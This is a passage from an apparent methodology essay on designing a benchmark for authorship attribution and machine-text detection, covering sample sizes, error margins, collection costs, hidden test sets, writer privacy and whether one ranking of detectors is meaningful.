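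Before release, the organisers would run the length, punctuation and content-word tests for artefacts. A reasonable rule is to repair the data if length or punctuation alone gives an AUC above 0.55, which corresponds to a separation of 0.18. A clue of that strength, if independent of a detector's other evidence, would raise a separation of 2 to only 2.01, but it matters more in difficult tests, where it would raise a separation of 0.50 to 0.53. A person would have to judge a high score from content words. The n-gram and compression baselines should stay in the published ranking every year.

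### What these sizes would support

The table uses the earlier formula for related test results and assumes a correlation of 0.1 between results for the same writer or the same assignment. Margins are at 95% confidence.

| Part | Size | Conclusion it would support |
|---|---|---|
| All assigned texts | 1,000 writers, nine texts each | An accuracy of 70%, give or take 1.3 points |
| One genre | The same writers, three texts each | An accuracy of 70%, give or take 1.8 points |
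| Machine texts by one model | 90 assignments, ten texts each | A detection rate of 70%, give or take 4 points |
| Extra human texts | 3,000 other people, one text each | A false-positive rate below 0.1%, if there are no errors |
| Long-term writing | 200 people, ten test texts each | An accuracy of 70%, give or take 2.8 points |

If the correlation were 0.3, the first margin would grow to 1.7 points.

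The extra human texts are necessary because a detector's errors may depend on who is writing. If they do, 1,000 writers would be too few to confirm a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

The benchmark includes long-term writing because the assigned texts alone would favour methods that need little text. When topic and genre are both new, only four of a writer's other eight texts are available as known writing. These total about 3,200 words, far below the 50,000 or more at which BERT began to catch up with n-grams in Valla. With so little text, a benchmark could control topic and genre perfectly and still rank BERT too low for investigators who have years of a suspect's emails. The 200 people in the last row would therefore each donate at least 100,000 words of existing writing.

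Crossed data is expensive to collect. At 600 words an hour, nine texts take 12 hours. At $20 an hour, the 1,000 writers would cost $240,000 and the 3,000 single texts another $80,000, not including supervision or checking. Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues used a fuller design with 21 students, covering six genres and six topics, which would take four times as long per person. Using three genres and three topics avoids most of that extra expense but covers fewer situations.

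### Balance and realism

People don't usually write opinion columns on assigned topics in a supervised room. When they do, they may be more careful than in their own messages, and they have less reason to use private jokes or a favourite emoji. *STEB* keeps natural text lengths so that its tests resemble what people really write.

A disadvantage of a natural collection is that it contains few rare cases. Huang and colleagues set targets for language, genre and length in AuthBench, but they filled gaps with whatever was available. They acknowledge that the benchmark's languages, genres and lengths remain entangled, and four sources supply 74.4% of it.

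Part of this conflict disappears if a benchmark has equal numbers of texts in each condition and publishes every score, because users can then calculate an average for any mix. Suppose 80% of an investigator's cases are letters, 10% columns and 10% stories. If each genre's accuracy has an independent margin of 1.8 points, the weighted average has a margin of 1.8 × √(0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or about 1.5 points.

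Reweighting can correct the proportions of letters and stories, but it can't make an assigned letter resemble a spontaneous one. Donated writing helps check whether that difference affects the rankings. If two programs rank the same way on assigned and donated texts, the artificial setting probably didn't determine their order. If the rankings differ, the result is harder to interpret, because the donated texts are closer to real use but their topics may favor one program.

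### Keeping the test set hidden

The 1,000 main writers should remain hidden, with another 200 made public for training and development. Programs would learn from the hidden writers' known texts inside a closed system like TIRA. Someone with no detector in the comparison should run it and give older methods as much tuning time as new ones.

Even when the test texts are hidden, the scores reveal a little about them. If a team submits 20 equally good versions of a program and their errors are independent, the best one will score about 1.9 standard errors above its true accuracy. With the 9,000 assigned texts, that is 1.2 points. Real versions of one program make many of the same errors, so the gain would be smaller. A limit of two scored submissions a year would almost eliminate this gain.

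Commercial detectors are harder to include because they usually run on the company's own computers, so testing them would reveal the hidden texts to a competitor in the ranking. The organisers could set aside the texts of a tenth of the writers for these services, run every other program on the same texts, and publish them afterwards. This comparison would be fair but less precise, because it would cover fewer writers.

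Publishing old texts also lets other researchers look for errors, as Dingfelder and Riess did with DetectRL. The organisers could replace a third of the writers each year and release the texts of those who leave. At the same rates of pay, that would cost about $80,000 a year. The texts of the remaining two thirds would let the organisers compare scores from one year to the next. Developers may train language models on texts once they are public, so new human texts matter most for testing detectors that rely on word probabilities.

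A standard benchmark would need the writers' consent to publish their texts. An authorship benchmark can also be used to train systems that identify anonymous people, and removing names gives limited protection. AuthBench replaces each username with a code calculated from a standard public formula that uses no secret value, so anyone who suspects a certain user is in the data can calculate that user's code and check. Searching for the text online may also turn up the original post. Huang and colleagues relied on the terms of the original sources and didn't contact the people whose texts they used.

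For sources with restrictive or unclear terms, AuthBench provides instructions for rebuilding the data instead of distributing the texts. This respects the terms better, but people delete posts, so two laboratories that rebuild the collection a year apart may get different test sets. Paid participants could agree in advance to have their writing used in a hidden test set, published later, or both.

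### Whether one ranking is enough

Even on a standard benchmark, a single ranking of programs would often be misleading. In AuthBench, different models lead on literature, news and social media, and the best model for the shortest texts isn't the best for the longest. An overall average has to weight these conditions, and no set of weights suits both a historian with a disputed novel and a platform with millions of short posts.

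It would be safer to rank one program above another only if it leads by more than the margin of error in every condition, and otherwise to report no overall order. The margin must also grow with the number of comparisons. If two equally accurate programs get different results on 20% of the assigned texts, one would lead by more than 1.2 points by chance in only 5% of such comparisons. But 50 equally accurate programs form 1,225 pairs, so about 61 pairs would show a lead that large. To keep the chance of even one false lead below 5%, the required lead rises to about 2.6 points.

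Many practical decisions don't require a full ranking of detectors. A school that wants to check 300-word essays needs the detection rates at that length and at a false-positive rate it can accept. If three detectors' rates differ by less than the margin of error, the school can choose among them on price or privacy.
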